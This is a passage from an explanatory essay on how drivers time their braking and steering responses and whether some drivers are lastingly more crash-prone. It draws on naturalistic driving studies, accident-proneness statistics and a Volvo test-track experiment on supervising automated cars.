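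Markkula and colleagues tested this assumption on recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, events in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a collision. The recordings came from cars, lorries and buses. The researchers measured looming, the growth of the other vehicle's image on the driver's eye, from the video of the road ahead. If the vehicle fills an angle θ in the driver's view, looming is the rate at which that angle grows, relative to its size:

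τ⁻¹ = (dθ/dt)/θ ≈ closing speed/gap

The looming value is roughly one divided by the time to collision, so a value of 0.2 per second means that the cars will collide in about five seconds if their speeds stay the same.

A looming value of 0.2 separated two patterns of braking. In 142 events, the driver had been looking away and looked back when looming was already above 0.2. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, and the average was 0.42 s. In another 122 events, the driver saw looming grow from below 0.2. Of these drivers, 66% braked in the second after it passed 0.2, 16% braked before that and 18% braked more than a second afterwards. The drivers who had looked away reacted faster because the image was already growing fast when they looked back, not because they had better reflexes.

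Brake lights explained much less. In 59% of these 264 events, the lights of the vehicle ahead were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. In the remaining 34%, the driver usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after.

A short calculation shows how this can create differences where the drivers do not differ at all. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed with a gap *g*, and the leader brakes at a constant rate *b*. If the follower does nothing, looming reaches 0.2 per second after

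t = √(25 + 2g/b) − 5 seconds

The next table applies this to one driver who always brakes half a second after looming reaches 0.2.

| Gap | Leader's braking | Looming reaches 0.2 after | Follower brakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 6 m/s² | 0.6 s | 1.1 s |
| 40 m | 6 m/s² | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| 40 m | 3 m/s² | 2.2 s | 2.7 s |

If an experimenter measured from when the brake lights came on, the same person's response time would range from 1.1 to 2.7 s. Markkula and colleagues found a similar range in four simulator studies in which a car overtook the participant and then braked. Average response times ran from about 1 to 3 s, depending on speeds, gaps and how hard the car braked.

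Those simulator studies also help to show that the scarcity of responses below 0.2 doesn't simply reflect which events the researchers had. Drivers who brake early seldom end up in a collection of crashes and near-crashes, but the simulators recorded early and late responders alike, and the timing pattern from the real emergencies still accounted for 73% of the variation in the simulator averages. This percentage applies to differences between the averages of four studies, so looming may explain a different share of the differences between people.

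In the recordings, drivers braked, with or without steering, in 309 of the 323 events that the researchers kept. They only steered in four and made no manoeuvre in ten. These figures overstate how reliably drivers respond, because a near-crash by definition includes an evasive manoeuvre, so all ten failures to respond were among the 99 crashes. The researchers had also excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the critical moment, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had last been closed. In rear-end crashes, then, most of the drivers who did nothing had not looked.

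### How accumulating evidence spreads the times

A fixed looming threshold would predict that all attentive drivers brake at the same point. To explain why they do not, Markkula and colleagues use an evidence-accumulation model, a type of model that psychologists developed for simple laboratory decisions. In this account, evidence that braking is necessary builds up in the driver's brain, and the driver brakes when the total, *A*, reaches a threshold. In simplified form:

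dA/dt = k·L(t) + E − C + noise

*L* is looming and *k* is how strongly the driver responds to it. *E* is other evidence that braking will be needed, such as brake lights, and *C* is evidence that it will not, such as a turn signal on the car ahead. The noise represents random fluctuations in nerve cell activity.

At first, looming is too weak to add to the evidence for braking, so even an attentive driver does not respond. As looming grows, evidence builds up slowly, and small random fluctuations make braking times vary widely. Close to the collision, looming grows so fast that the evidence reaches the threshold almost at once despite these fluctuations, so a driver who looks up only at this stage brakes quickly.

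The equation also allows for lasting differences. Leave out the noise and the other cues, set the threshold to 1, and let the car approach an obstacle at constant speed, *T* seconds away when the driver first sees it. Looming is then 1/(T − t), and the driver brakes after

t = T·(1 − e^(−1/k))

Each driver uses up a fixed fraction of the available time, 22% for a responsive driver with *k* = 4 and 39% for a less responsive one with *k* = 2 (both values of *k* are invented). The two drivers fare as follows at 72 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s².

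| Obstacle first visible | Responsive driver brakes after | Less responsive driver brakes after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m ahead (T = 5 s) | 1.1 s | 2.0 s | both stop |
| 40 m ahead (T = 2 s) | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | the less responsive driver hits it at about 28 km/h |

The two drivers' reaction times differ by nearly 0.9 s in the row where the gap doesn't affect whether there is a crash, and by about 0.3 s in the row where it does. No single reaction time fits both rows for either driver. In the recordings, Markkula and colleagues likewise found that both the average time to braking and its spread grew roughly in proportion to the time left before a collision.

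In this model, a driver's responsiveness depends on driving style, drowsiness, visibility and expectations, which can come from the driver, the occasion or the situation. In the recordings, some of the attentive drivers who braked very late had been misled. In one example, a slower vehicle signalled that it was leaving the motorway, then stayed in the lane and stopped. The signal counted as evidence against braking, so more looming was needed to trigger it. A supervising driver who trusts the car to brake by itself would have similar evidence against acting.

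*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a driver's response as a change of belief. The driver expects other road users to act in a certain way, and surprising observations, those that contradict this expectation, push the driver towards a new one. Response time therefore starts from the surprising evidence, such as looming, a car drifting out of its lane or a cyclist failing to slow down. This extends the approach beyond rear-end conflicts and gives researchers a way to choose a starting point when no single event marks the hazard. The difficulty is that they now have to work out what the driver believed beforehand.

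A simple probability calculation shows how much a driver's beliefs can affect braking time. Suppose one driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the car ahead will stop, while another has seen its turn signal and puts the chance at 0.1%. Each tenth of a second of watching doubles the odds that the car will stop, and both drivers brake once they are 90% sure. The first driver brakes after 0.6 s and the second after 1.3 s. Their eyesight and reflexes are equally good, so the difference comes entirely from the information they started with.

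### How much variation remains between drivers

Drivers still differ when the situation is nearly the same for all of them. In the gantry trial, the middle 70% of braking times ran from 1.18 to 1.84 s. Drivers aged 45 and over had a slightly faster median than younger drivers (1.32 s against 1.45 s) but a slower 85th percentile (2.21 s against 1.66 s). Each person encountered the gantry only once, so the trial cannot show whether the slowest older drivers are always slow.

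The real emergencies also leave open how much of the variation in braking times comes from lasting differences between drivers. In the 90 events where brake lights came on during the driver's last look, times to braking still had a standard deviation of 0.77 s, even when Markkula and colleagues counted them from the moment looming reached 0.2. This variation includes lasting differences between drivers, momentary lapses and features of the situation that looming misses. The researchers fitted common distributions to groups of events, separating cars from heavier vehicles and attentive drivers from those who had looked away, but did not estimate each driver's responsiveness.

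Repeating the hazard is the obvious remedy, but drivers learn to anticipate it, as they did in the TRL trial with emerging pedestrians and cars. Each of its 36 drivers met five emergencies in each of three drives. The average response time to a pedestrian from the left fell only from 0.8 to 0.7 s, but this understates how much the surprise wore off, because the average covered only drivers who still had a foot on the accelerator when the pedestrian entered the road. Their number fell from 19 in the first drive to 15 and then 10, as drivers who had learned to anticipate the pedestrian dropped out of the average. Across the events, drivers were already braking in 24% of cases.

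Those early responses are weak evidence of lasting differences between drivers. Coley and colleagues list 18 occasions on which a driver braked before the pedestrian from the left had entered the road. Of the 12 drivers who did this, five did it in more than one drive. If all drivers had been equally likely to brake early in a given drive, two or three would have been expected to do so more than once. Chance could easily explain the difference, and some drivers may have braked early because they had been told to keep to a certain speed.

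Repeated tests are fairer when drivers expect the task. In the trial with the red bar, people knew the signal and the required response from the start, but their average time on the first motorway section still fell from 1.16 s on the first day to 0.97 s on the third. Ranking drivers on such a task would show who responds quickly when ready, but they may not be the same drivers who quickly realise that something is wrong.

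Giving each driver two comparable surprises would be a fairer test of lasting differences, but it would take many people. With 24 drivers and an observed correlation of 0.5 between the first and second times, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.75, so lasting differences could account for anywhere from about an eighth to three quarters of the variance. With 200 drivers, the interval narrows to between 0.39 and 0.60.

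## A year of ordinary driving: whether the same drivers keep having crashes

Researchers can record people's ordinary driving for months and count how often each driver crashes, instead of surprising each driver once. They have to allow for chance, since some drivers would have several crashes in a year even if everyone drove equally well.

### The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study

In the early 2000s, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted sensors and five cameras to 100 cars around Washington, DC. Each car stayed in the study for 12 to 13 months, and together they covered about 2 million miles (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006, *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*). The drivers received no special instructions, and no experimenter rode with them. Most (78) used their own cars.

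*Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of 109 main drivers, including replacements for a few who left. Another 132 relatives and friends sometimes drove the cars. To record more crashes, the team recruited many people under 25 and many who drove long distances. Virginia Tech (2005) acknowledged that the sample had no drivers aged 16–17 or over 74 and included little rural driving.

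The researchers defined a crash as any contact that transferred measurable energy. This included hitting a kerb at more than 35 mph, so many of the crashes would not have appeared in police records. An evasive manoeuvre counted as a near-crash only if it came close to the limits of the vehicle. Incidents were milder events, either a gentler evasive manoeuvre or a very close pass in which nobody reacted.

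Software searched the recordings for signs of trouble, such as braking at 0.6 g or more, and staff reviewed video of more than 110,000 flagged moments. They found 69 crashes, plus 13 with incomplete data, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents. Klauer and colleagues report that 7% of drivers had no event of any kind, while the worst 7% had at least three crashes or minor collisions in twelve months.

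### How many repeat crashers chance would produce

The Poisson distribution gives the number of crashes to expect if every driver has the same risk and each crash is independent of the others. If the average is *m* crashes per driver, the probability that a driver has *n* crashes is

P(n) = e^(−m)·mⁿ/n!

If all drivers were equally likely to crash and averaged 0.8 crashes a year, chance alone would leave 45% with none, 36% with one, 14% with two and 5% with three or more. Those 5% would be no worse than the rest, though they might look like bad drivers.

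The study's own average number of crashes per driver depends on how many crashes and drivers are counted. The 13 crashes with incomplete data still happened, but the relatives and friends probably had some of the 82 crashes, and it is unclear how many.

| Crashes | Shared among | Average per driver | Three or more by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 109 main drivers | 0.75 | 4.1% |
| 69 | 109 main drivers | 0.63 | 2.7% |
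| 82 | all 241 drivers | 0.34 | 0.5% |

If the worst 7% were main drivers, there were about eight of them. With the average in the first row, we would expect four or five, and eight or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With the lower average in the second row, that would happen only about 1% of the time. The last row is the least realistic because most of the relatives and friends drove only occasionally.

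These comparisons also assume that everyone drove equally far, but 29 of the main drivers covered 9,000 miles or less and 13 covered more than 21,000. That difference would spread out the crash counts even if everyone had the same risk per mile. On the other hand, the researchers replaced some drivers who crashed leased cars repeatedly, so the highest counts might otherwise have been higher. Even so, the repeat crashes are weak evidence of lasting differences between drivers.

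The drivers with no events are stronger evidence that drivers differed during that year. The cars had about 4.6 events of all kinds per 1,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver who covered only 2,000 miles would expect nine events, with about a 1 in 9,000 chance of none. Drivers without an event must have driven very little, used unusually quiet roads or driven differently from the others. We can't tell which from the count. Because the software flagged hard braking, it would also rarely have recorded an event for someone who always braked gently.

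### The shell workers and the idea of accident proneness

Statisticians met the same problem in British munitions factories during the First World War. In *Accident Proneness*, Haight (2001) reproduces the accident counts of 647 women who made six-inch shells over five weeks in 1918. He compares these counts with the Poisson distribution and with the negative binomial distribution, which allows people to have different risks.

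| Accidents | Workers | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the negative binomial model, each worker's accidents follow a Poisson distribution, but her average differs from those of her colleagues. These averages follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can have a long tail of high-risk people. The counts then have a variance, *V*, greater than their mean, *M*, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. The excess measures how much the workers' own averages differ:

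share of variance between people = (V − M)/V

For the shell workers, the mean accident count was 0.465 and the variance about 0.691, so differences between workers would account for 33% of the variance and chance for the other 67%. If those differences lasted, the workers' accident counts in two equally long periods should correlate at about 0.33.

A good fit does not show why the workers' risks differed. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, give two possible explanations. People might differ in their liability to accidents from the start, or they might start with the same liability and have it changed by their first accident. For example, a worker who burns her fingers and becomes nervous might then have more accidents. MacKenzie (1985), in *Covariate Models for Accident Data*, calls these hypotheses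 "proneness" and "contagion". Greenwood and Yule expected both processes to operate.

According to Haight, Irwin proved in 1941 that contagion can produce exactly the same negative binomial distribution. Circumstances could also explain part of the spread, because the data on the shell workers combined different factories and times. A careful woman in a dangerous workshop might have more accidents than a careless one in a safe workshop.

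The idea that some people are "accident prone" nevertheless became popular. In 1938, a report to the US House of Representatives described a small group of accident-prone drivers and claimed that half of a driver's record could predict the other half. This appealed to public agencies, which hoped to prevent accidents cheaply by finding these people and cancelling their licences. But psychologists spent decades looking for a test that would identify them and found only weak correlations.

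Critics also attacked the claim that a small share of drivers has a large share of accidents. The group that seems responsible gets smaller as the period studied gets shorter. Moore (1956) pointed out that Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, of whom at most 200,000 were in injury accidents, so about 3% of drivers had all the injury accidents that year. In an average hour, about 25 drivers had all of that hour's injury accidents.

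A better test is whether people who have many accidents in one period also have many in the next. Adelstein (1952) followed railway shunters in South Africa for up to eleven years. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not have a significantly higher rate than the others over the next three years. Among the 122 men with eleven years of records, he found stronger evidence of lasting differences, but the correlations between periods were small.

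Haight considered accident proneness discredited as a scientific explanation, partly because he thought the shell workers' accidents differed inconsequentially from a Poisson distribution. That seems too dismissive, because 26 women had at least three accidents and the Poisson distribution predicted eight. His objection that nobody could measure an individual's proneness is more persuasive. He suspected that proneness existed anyway, but that clumsy people found ways to compensate.

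### High-risk groups and what happens to them later

Modern researchers usually use the term "differential crash involvement", which does not imply that a single personal trait causes crashes. They still often group drivers by how many events they have had. Klauer and colleagues counted the crashes and near-crashes for which the main driver was at least partly at fault, then divided 101 drivers into three groups.

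| Group | Drivers | Average events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39 | 63 |
| Moderately safe | 47 | 460 |
| Unsafe | 15 | 2,113 |

The unsafe group made up 15% of the drivers and would have had 57% of the events if everyone had driven the same distance. A later analysis of the 100-Car data by Guo and Fang, reviewed in *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019), formed the groups with a clustering algorithm and put about 6% of drivers in the high-risk group. High-risk drivers averaged 3.95 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.39 for the low-risk group. At equal mileage, they would have about 31% of the events. Events are similarly concentrated among professional drivers. In *Identifying high-risk commercial truck drivers using a naturalistic approach*, the risky drivers in a sample of 200 had 50.3% of the safety-critical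 events but drove only 7.1% of the miles.

All three analyses sorted drivers by the same events they then compared, so Moore's criticism applies. Some drivers were in the worst group partly because they had been unlucky.

The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a much larger American study, allows a test over two periods of whether the same drivers keep having crashes. It recorded over 3,500 drivers, who had about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. The drivers were aged 16 to 95, according to National Academies Press, but the study deliberately included extra young and old people, so the sample does not represent all American drivers.

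Engström and colleagues compared two consecutive three-month periods for 1,809 of these drivers. In each period, they ranked drivers by crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles. They defined the high-risk group as the highest-ranked drivers who together accounted for 80% of the total rate. In the first period, 25.4% of the drivers were in this group.

Engström and colleagues take this concentration as strong evidence that drivers differ, but chance could also produce it. Suppose 1,000 identical drivers average 0.4 events each, or 400 in total. By chance, about 62 drivers would have two or more events, and 268 would have one. Those 62 drivers would account for about 132 events, and another 188 drivers with one event each would bring the total to 320. So 250 drivers, or 25%, would account for 80% of the events.

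The second period provides the real evidence.

| Group in the first three months | Low-risk in the next three | High-risk in the next three |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (1,350 drivers) | 1,107 (82%) | 243 (18%) |
| High-risk (459 drivers) | 275 (60%) | 184 (40%) |

If drivers had no lasting differences, about 24% of each group should have been high-risk in the second period. Instead, drivers from the high-risk group were 2.23 times as likely as those from the low-risk group to be high-risk in that period. However, most of the high-risk drivers left the group. Some may have been unlucky in the first period, so leaving the group does not show that they became better drivers. A driver with one event in 500 miles had a rate of 2 per 1,000 miles, four times that of a driver with two events in 4,000 miles.

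If a road authority had banned every driver in the first high-risk group, it would have removed only 184 (43%) of the 427 drivers who were high-risk in the next period. It would also have banned 275 people who were low-risk in that period. An employer who used a few months of driving records to choose people to supervise automated cars would face the same problem.

Drivers' repeated high crash rates may also come partly from the situations they drive in. Someone who commutes through a difficult junction faces the same risk every day. This explanation is less likely for crashes that the driver helped to cause. In a study by West and colleagues (1992), which Engström and colleagues review, drivers who reported a crash in one year had twice the odds of another in the next two years. When the researchers counted only crashes that the driver's own behaviour had contributed to, drivers who reported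 one had four times the odds of another.

### What predicts a high-risk driver

Age was one of the clearer predictors. The unsafe drivers in the 100-Car Study averaged 27 years old and the safe drivers 39, and Guo and Fang also found that drivers under 25 had many more crashes and near-crashes. Age and driving experience were so closely correlated in the study (0.97) that the researchers could not separate their effects. Klauer and colleagues found that unsafe drivers also scored lower on agreeableness, which includes cooperation and consideration for others, but this trait predicted events only weakly. Safe and unsafe drivers did not differ significantly in the violations and accidents they reported for the previous five years.

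In the SHRP 2 data, high-risk drivers were more likely to be young, report traffic violations and seek thrills, but these differences were small. Hard braking distinguished them better. If one driver is picked at random from each group, ignoring ties, the high-risk driver has the higher rate of hard stops about two times in three. The high-risk driver has the higher sensation-seeking score 57% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Part of the link with hard braking arises because drivers often brake hard to escape a near-crash, and the researchers counted hard stops and near-crashes over the same three months.

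Engström and colleagues also tried to use age, questionnaire answers and driving style to identify drivers who would have at least one crash or near-crash in six months. Their regression model was right for 62% of the drivers whose data had not been used to fit it. The published error rates imply that about 56% of these drivers had a crash or near-crash, so predicting one for every driver would have been nearly as accurate.

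For crashes alone, the model's accuracy rose to 80% because about 80% of the drivers had no crash. It identified none of the drivers who crashed, and a second type of model identified only 1.4% of them.

There may have been too few crashes for the models to learn from. Engström and colleagues also suggest that near-crashes are more closely related to aggressive driving, which their measures captured, while crashes more often involve a driver who is looking away when something unexpected happens. If so, people who brake hard and follow closely may have many near-crashes without being the most likely to crash. To find drivers at high risk of crashing, researchers would then need to measure how often and how long each person looks away.

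### What the 94% figure measures

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, surveyed American crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, investigators identified a critical reason, usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They attributed this failure to a driver in 94% of crashes, and to a vehicle or the environment in most of the others. The agency cautions that a critical reason is not necessarily the cause of the crash and does not establish who was at fault, but people often cite the figure as showing that human error causes 94% of crashes.

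Most crashes happen only when several things go wrong. Engström and colleagues describe a common combination in which a driver follows too closely and glances away just as the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. An investigator might record the glance as the critical reason, but a longer gap or automatic braking could also have prevented the crash.

The 94% figure also doesn't measure how much drivers differ. If all drivers were identical and each looked away for two seconds now and then, every crash could have a driver-related critical reason, yet replacing one driver with another would prevent none of them. If instead half of the drivers crashed once a decade and the other half three times, making the worse drivers as safe as the better ones would halve the number of crashes. Investigators could attribute 94% of crashes to drivers in either population, and that share could stay the same after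 the worse drivers improved.

The figure also does not mean that automation would prevent 94% of crashes. An automated car might avoid the driver's mistake but fail to recognise the same hazard, or it might crash in a situation that most drivers handle easily.

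## The Volvo test-track experiment: 76 supervising drivers and one obstacle

Researchers at Volvo Cars staged a failure of this kind on a test track. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which 106 drivers had to supervise a car that steered and controlled its own speed, and correct its failures. In the second and third, 76 drivers came upon an obstacle that the car did nothing to avoid. Fifty-five avoided it themselves, and the other 21 hit it while looking at it.

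### The drive and the obstacle

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the video of these 76 drivers and timed each driver's actions. The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg. They followed a robot-driven XC90 at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The participants' car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was in control. This technique, known as Wizard of Oz, let the researchers imitate highly reliable automation without building it.

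After 30 minutes, the car went round a bend and over a crest.

| Time before reaching the obstacle | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 s (206 m) | the obstacle comes into view for the first time |
| 8 s | the road straightens and the lead car hides the obstacle |
| 3.5 s | the lead car starts to move out of the lane |
| about 3 s (60 m) | the obstacle comes back into view |

The obstacle was either a garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a parked car. The participant's car did not brake, steer or give a warning.

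At the first glimpse of the obstacle, 206 m away, a cautious driver who took a second to respond could have stopped by braking gently at 1 m/s², a third of the typical rate for a yellow light. Once the lead car had moved aside, the obstacle was 60 m away, as in the earlier stopping example, in which a driver had 1.7 s to start braking hard.

The car's inaction was a limitation that the researchers had explained in advance, not a malfunction. Sixteen drivers had read moderately detailed written instructions, and the other 60 had received more detailed classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise the car continuously, as attentively as in normal driving, and to steer or brake whenever necessary. Their examples of situations the car could not handle included potholes and objects in the lane.

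If a participant looked away for a long time or repeatedly, the test leader, who also sat in the back, triggered a message on the instrument panel to watch the road. Drivers who ignored it got a more insistent version, for instance with a sound. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after five seconds without contact and another, with a sound, after ten.

| Hands on the wheel | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
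|---|---|---|---|
| Required | car | 15 | 5 |
| Required | bag | 15 | 4 |
| Not required | car | 15 | 3 |
| Not required | bag | 31 | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%. This miss rate applies to one kind of failure after one kind of drive. At least 12 of the drivers who crashed had received the classroom training.

Some drivers may have reasonably decided to run over the garbage bag. About nine of the 13 drivers who hit the bag never steered, whereas seven of the eight who hit the car steered too late. But drivers who faced the car crashed about as often (27%) as those who faced the bag (28%), so indifference to the bag cannot explain the overall crash rate.

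### Noticing the obstacle but not acting

After the conflict, each driver rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Pipkorn and colleagues put 46 drivers in a high-trust group, 26 in a low-trust group and four in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise (median) | 7.6 s before the obstacle | 7.3 s before |
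| Hands on the wheel, if they were off it (median) | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Start of steering (median) | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |
| Braked | 1 of 46 | 4 of 26 |
| Crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |

A sign of surprise could be a change of expression, a fixed gaze or a movement such as stretching to see farther down the road. The typical driver in both groups showed one about four seconds before the lead car moved aside, but the low-trust drivers then got ready and steered about 0.8 s earlier than the high-trust drivers. The analysis counted drivers who never steered as steering at zero seconds, which makes the high-trust median somewhat later.

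A short calculation shows why 0.8 s mattered so much. To move a car *w* metres sideways at a constant lateral acceleration *a* takes

t = √(2w/a)

Moving the car 2 m sideways takes 1.0 s in a sharp swerve at 4 m/s² and 1.4 s in a gentler one at 2 m/s². The median high-trust driver started steering 1.1 s before the obstacle, which left barely enough time for the sharp swerve, and nearly half of the group crashed. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), which repeated the scenario with other drivers, adds that the drivers in the earlier experiment who steered but still crashed had started a second or less before the obstacle. Of all the drivers who crashed in that experiment, nearly half never steered, about a third never touched the wheel, and none braked.

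Interviews suggest that the drivers who crashed were waiting for the car to act. In the analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 95% of these drivers said they had expected it to, despite having been told otherwise. Some 77% had not realised that they needed to act, or had realised it too late. Of the drivers who avoided the obstacle, 85% had realised it, though some of them late. Victor and colleagues call it an expectation mismatch when a driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts how the car will respond.

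Even an alert driver loses time by waiting for the car to act. Suppose a driver expects the car to start steering 1.9 s before it reaches the obstacle, which is when the median low-trust driver started steering. If the car doesn't steer, the driver takes another 0.5 to 1 s to notice and turn the wheel, by which time the obstacle is only 0.9 to 1.4 s away. With so little time left, small differences in responsiveness that would be harmless on an ordinary drive determine which drivers crash.

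The same idea fits the evidence-accumulation model described earlier, in which trust in the car counts as evidence against acting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) on adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In the experiment, the system failed without warning as the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who knew their car would not slow down by itself.

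Twenty-five high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, so expectation doesn't fully explain the crashes. These drivers put their hands on the wheel and steered at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. They also seemed to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the drivers who crashed may therefore have been late to notice the obstacle as well as slow to act on it.

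### Why hands on the wheel made no measurable difference

Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). The rule did get drivers to keep their hands on the wheel (28 of the 30 had them there shortly before the crest), but it did not make them steer sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the two halves of the classroom-trained group. The median driver under the rule started steering 1.3 s before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 s for the median driver without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

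The timings suggest a reason. High-trust drivers whose hands were free put them on the wheel at a median of 1.23 s, and the median high-trust driver steered at 1.10 s. The two figures come from slightly different sets of drivers, but they imply that reaching for the wheel added only about a tenth of a second. Most of the delay came earlier, while the driver was still deciding whether to intervene, and a driver with both hands on the wheel can wait just as long for the car to act.

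However, thirty drivers are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the effect on crashes runs from a reduction of about 17 percentage points to an increase of about 25. The timing results make a large benefit unlikely for this kind of obstacle, but they are weak evidence about other failures. If a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite Llaneras and colleagues (2017), who found that drivers corrected a silent lane drift more successfully when they were required to hold the wheel after ignoring attention reminders. Holding the wheel also makes it harder to use a phone.

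Touching the wheel can also become a routine that has little to do with supervising. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to nudge the wheel regularly. One user sometimes forgot while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and prompted them to take over. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the system off.

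### Where crashers had looked earlier in the drive

Some differences between drivers existed before anyone saw the obstacle. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. They found that drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead relatively little, kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or were slow to look back after a reminder. The first pattern was the most common, present in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

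The first two patterns are almost opposites, so a camera that measures only how long drivers look ahead would miss some of those at risk. A driver who stares fixedly ahead may no longer be checking the scene.

In the second or so before the obstacle came into view, about 70% of the drivers who crashed were looking at the road at any given moment, compared with 86% of the others. After that, the two groups looked ahead about equally, more than 90% of the time for most of the approach. The reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road, as Victor and colleagues report, but did not make every driver ready to intervene.

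Tivesten and colleagues combined the three patterns in an algorithm that classified crashers very accurately. If drivers in this subset crashed at the same rate as the whole group, only about 15 of them crashed, so the algorithm needs to be tested on new drivers. Its value would also depend on what the car did with the result. Suppose it flagged 80% of future crashers and 10% of the others. Among 100 drivers, 28 of whom would crash, it would flag 22 of the crashers and seven others. If intervention worked for everyone flagged, about six crashes would remain. But another reminder to look ahead might not work, because many crashers had received reminders or were already looking ahead. Tivesten and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as reducing the assistance or turning it off.

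While supervising, the drivers who crashed had different glance patterns from the others for part of the half hour before the obstacle came into view. This is the experiment's best evidence that crashing was not pure chance at that moment. It does not establish lasting differences between drivers, because each driver met the obstacle only once.

### Trust ratings after a crash

Drivers rated their trust after the conflict, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. A driver who hit a parked car may say they trusted the automation because that would explain why they didn't act, while one who swerved in time may conclude that they had never really trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of causation.

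Hindsight could explain the whole pattern only if its effect were strong. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle, 25 (45%) reported high trust. If high trust had been equally common beforehand among the 21 drivers who crashed, nine or ten of them would already have had it. The crash would then have had to move the other 11 or 12 into the high-trust group, even though it had just given them a good reason to trust the car less.

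Other studies support a causal role for trust. Pipkorn and colleagues report that Körber and colleagues (2018) manipulated drivers' trust in an automated car beforehand and found that higher trust led to more collisions. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, high-trust drivers spent more time watching unrelated videos, while low-trust drivers checked the driving scene more often and found the task more demanding. The second study compared where drivers looked, so its result does not depend on drivers' explanations of a collision.

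On the Volvo scale, drivers rated their trust in the car's ability to handle this particular conflict, which is close to rating whether they had expected it to act. A person could be sceptical of automation in general and still assume that the car had detected an obvious obstacle. An employer therefore could not simply use such a rating to screen supervisors for a stable trait. Even if it did measure one, excluding everyone in the high-trust group would remove 46 drivers to prevent 21 crashes. The remaining drivers might still crash. None of the 26 low-trust drivers did, but the 95% interval for their crash rate reaches about 13%.

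### The missing comparison with ordinary driving

All 76 drivers supervised the automation and none drove the same route manually, so we cannot tell from the experiment alone how many people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car. Some manual drivers also crash when a lead vehicle suddenly swerves to reveal a stopped one.

Pipkorn and colleagues partly filled this gap by repeating the scenario with the balloon car. Fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control for 30 minutes, so the car kept its distance from the lead vehicle but the driver had to steer. All 15 avoided the obstacle. Another 33 drivers rode in a car that drove itself, then signalled them to take over before the obstacle became visible. None of them crashed either.

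The closest comparison for these 15 drivers, none of whom crashed, is the 30 supervising drivers who met the same balloon car, eight of whom crashed. If steering made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all eight crashes falling in the supervising group. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. The 15 drivers were all Volvo Cars employees, although none worked on automated driving, and they were told only to set a following distance and drive as usual. The group was also small, so the 95% interval for its crash rate runs from zero to 22%.

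The steering times are more informative than the crash counts because they suggest that supervision delayed even the drivers who avoided the obstacle comfortably. Drivers using adaptive cruise control started steering 2.8 s before the obstacle on average, only half a second after the lead car began to move. The median low-trust driver in the first experiment, who was supervising the car but did not expect it to act, started at 1.9 s. The drivers who crashed were at the late end of a group that had become slower as a whole, so replacing them with average supervisors would not restore the performance of people who steer for themselves.

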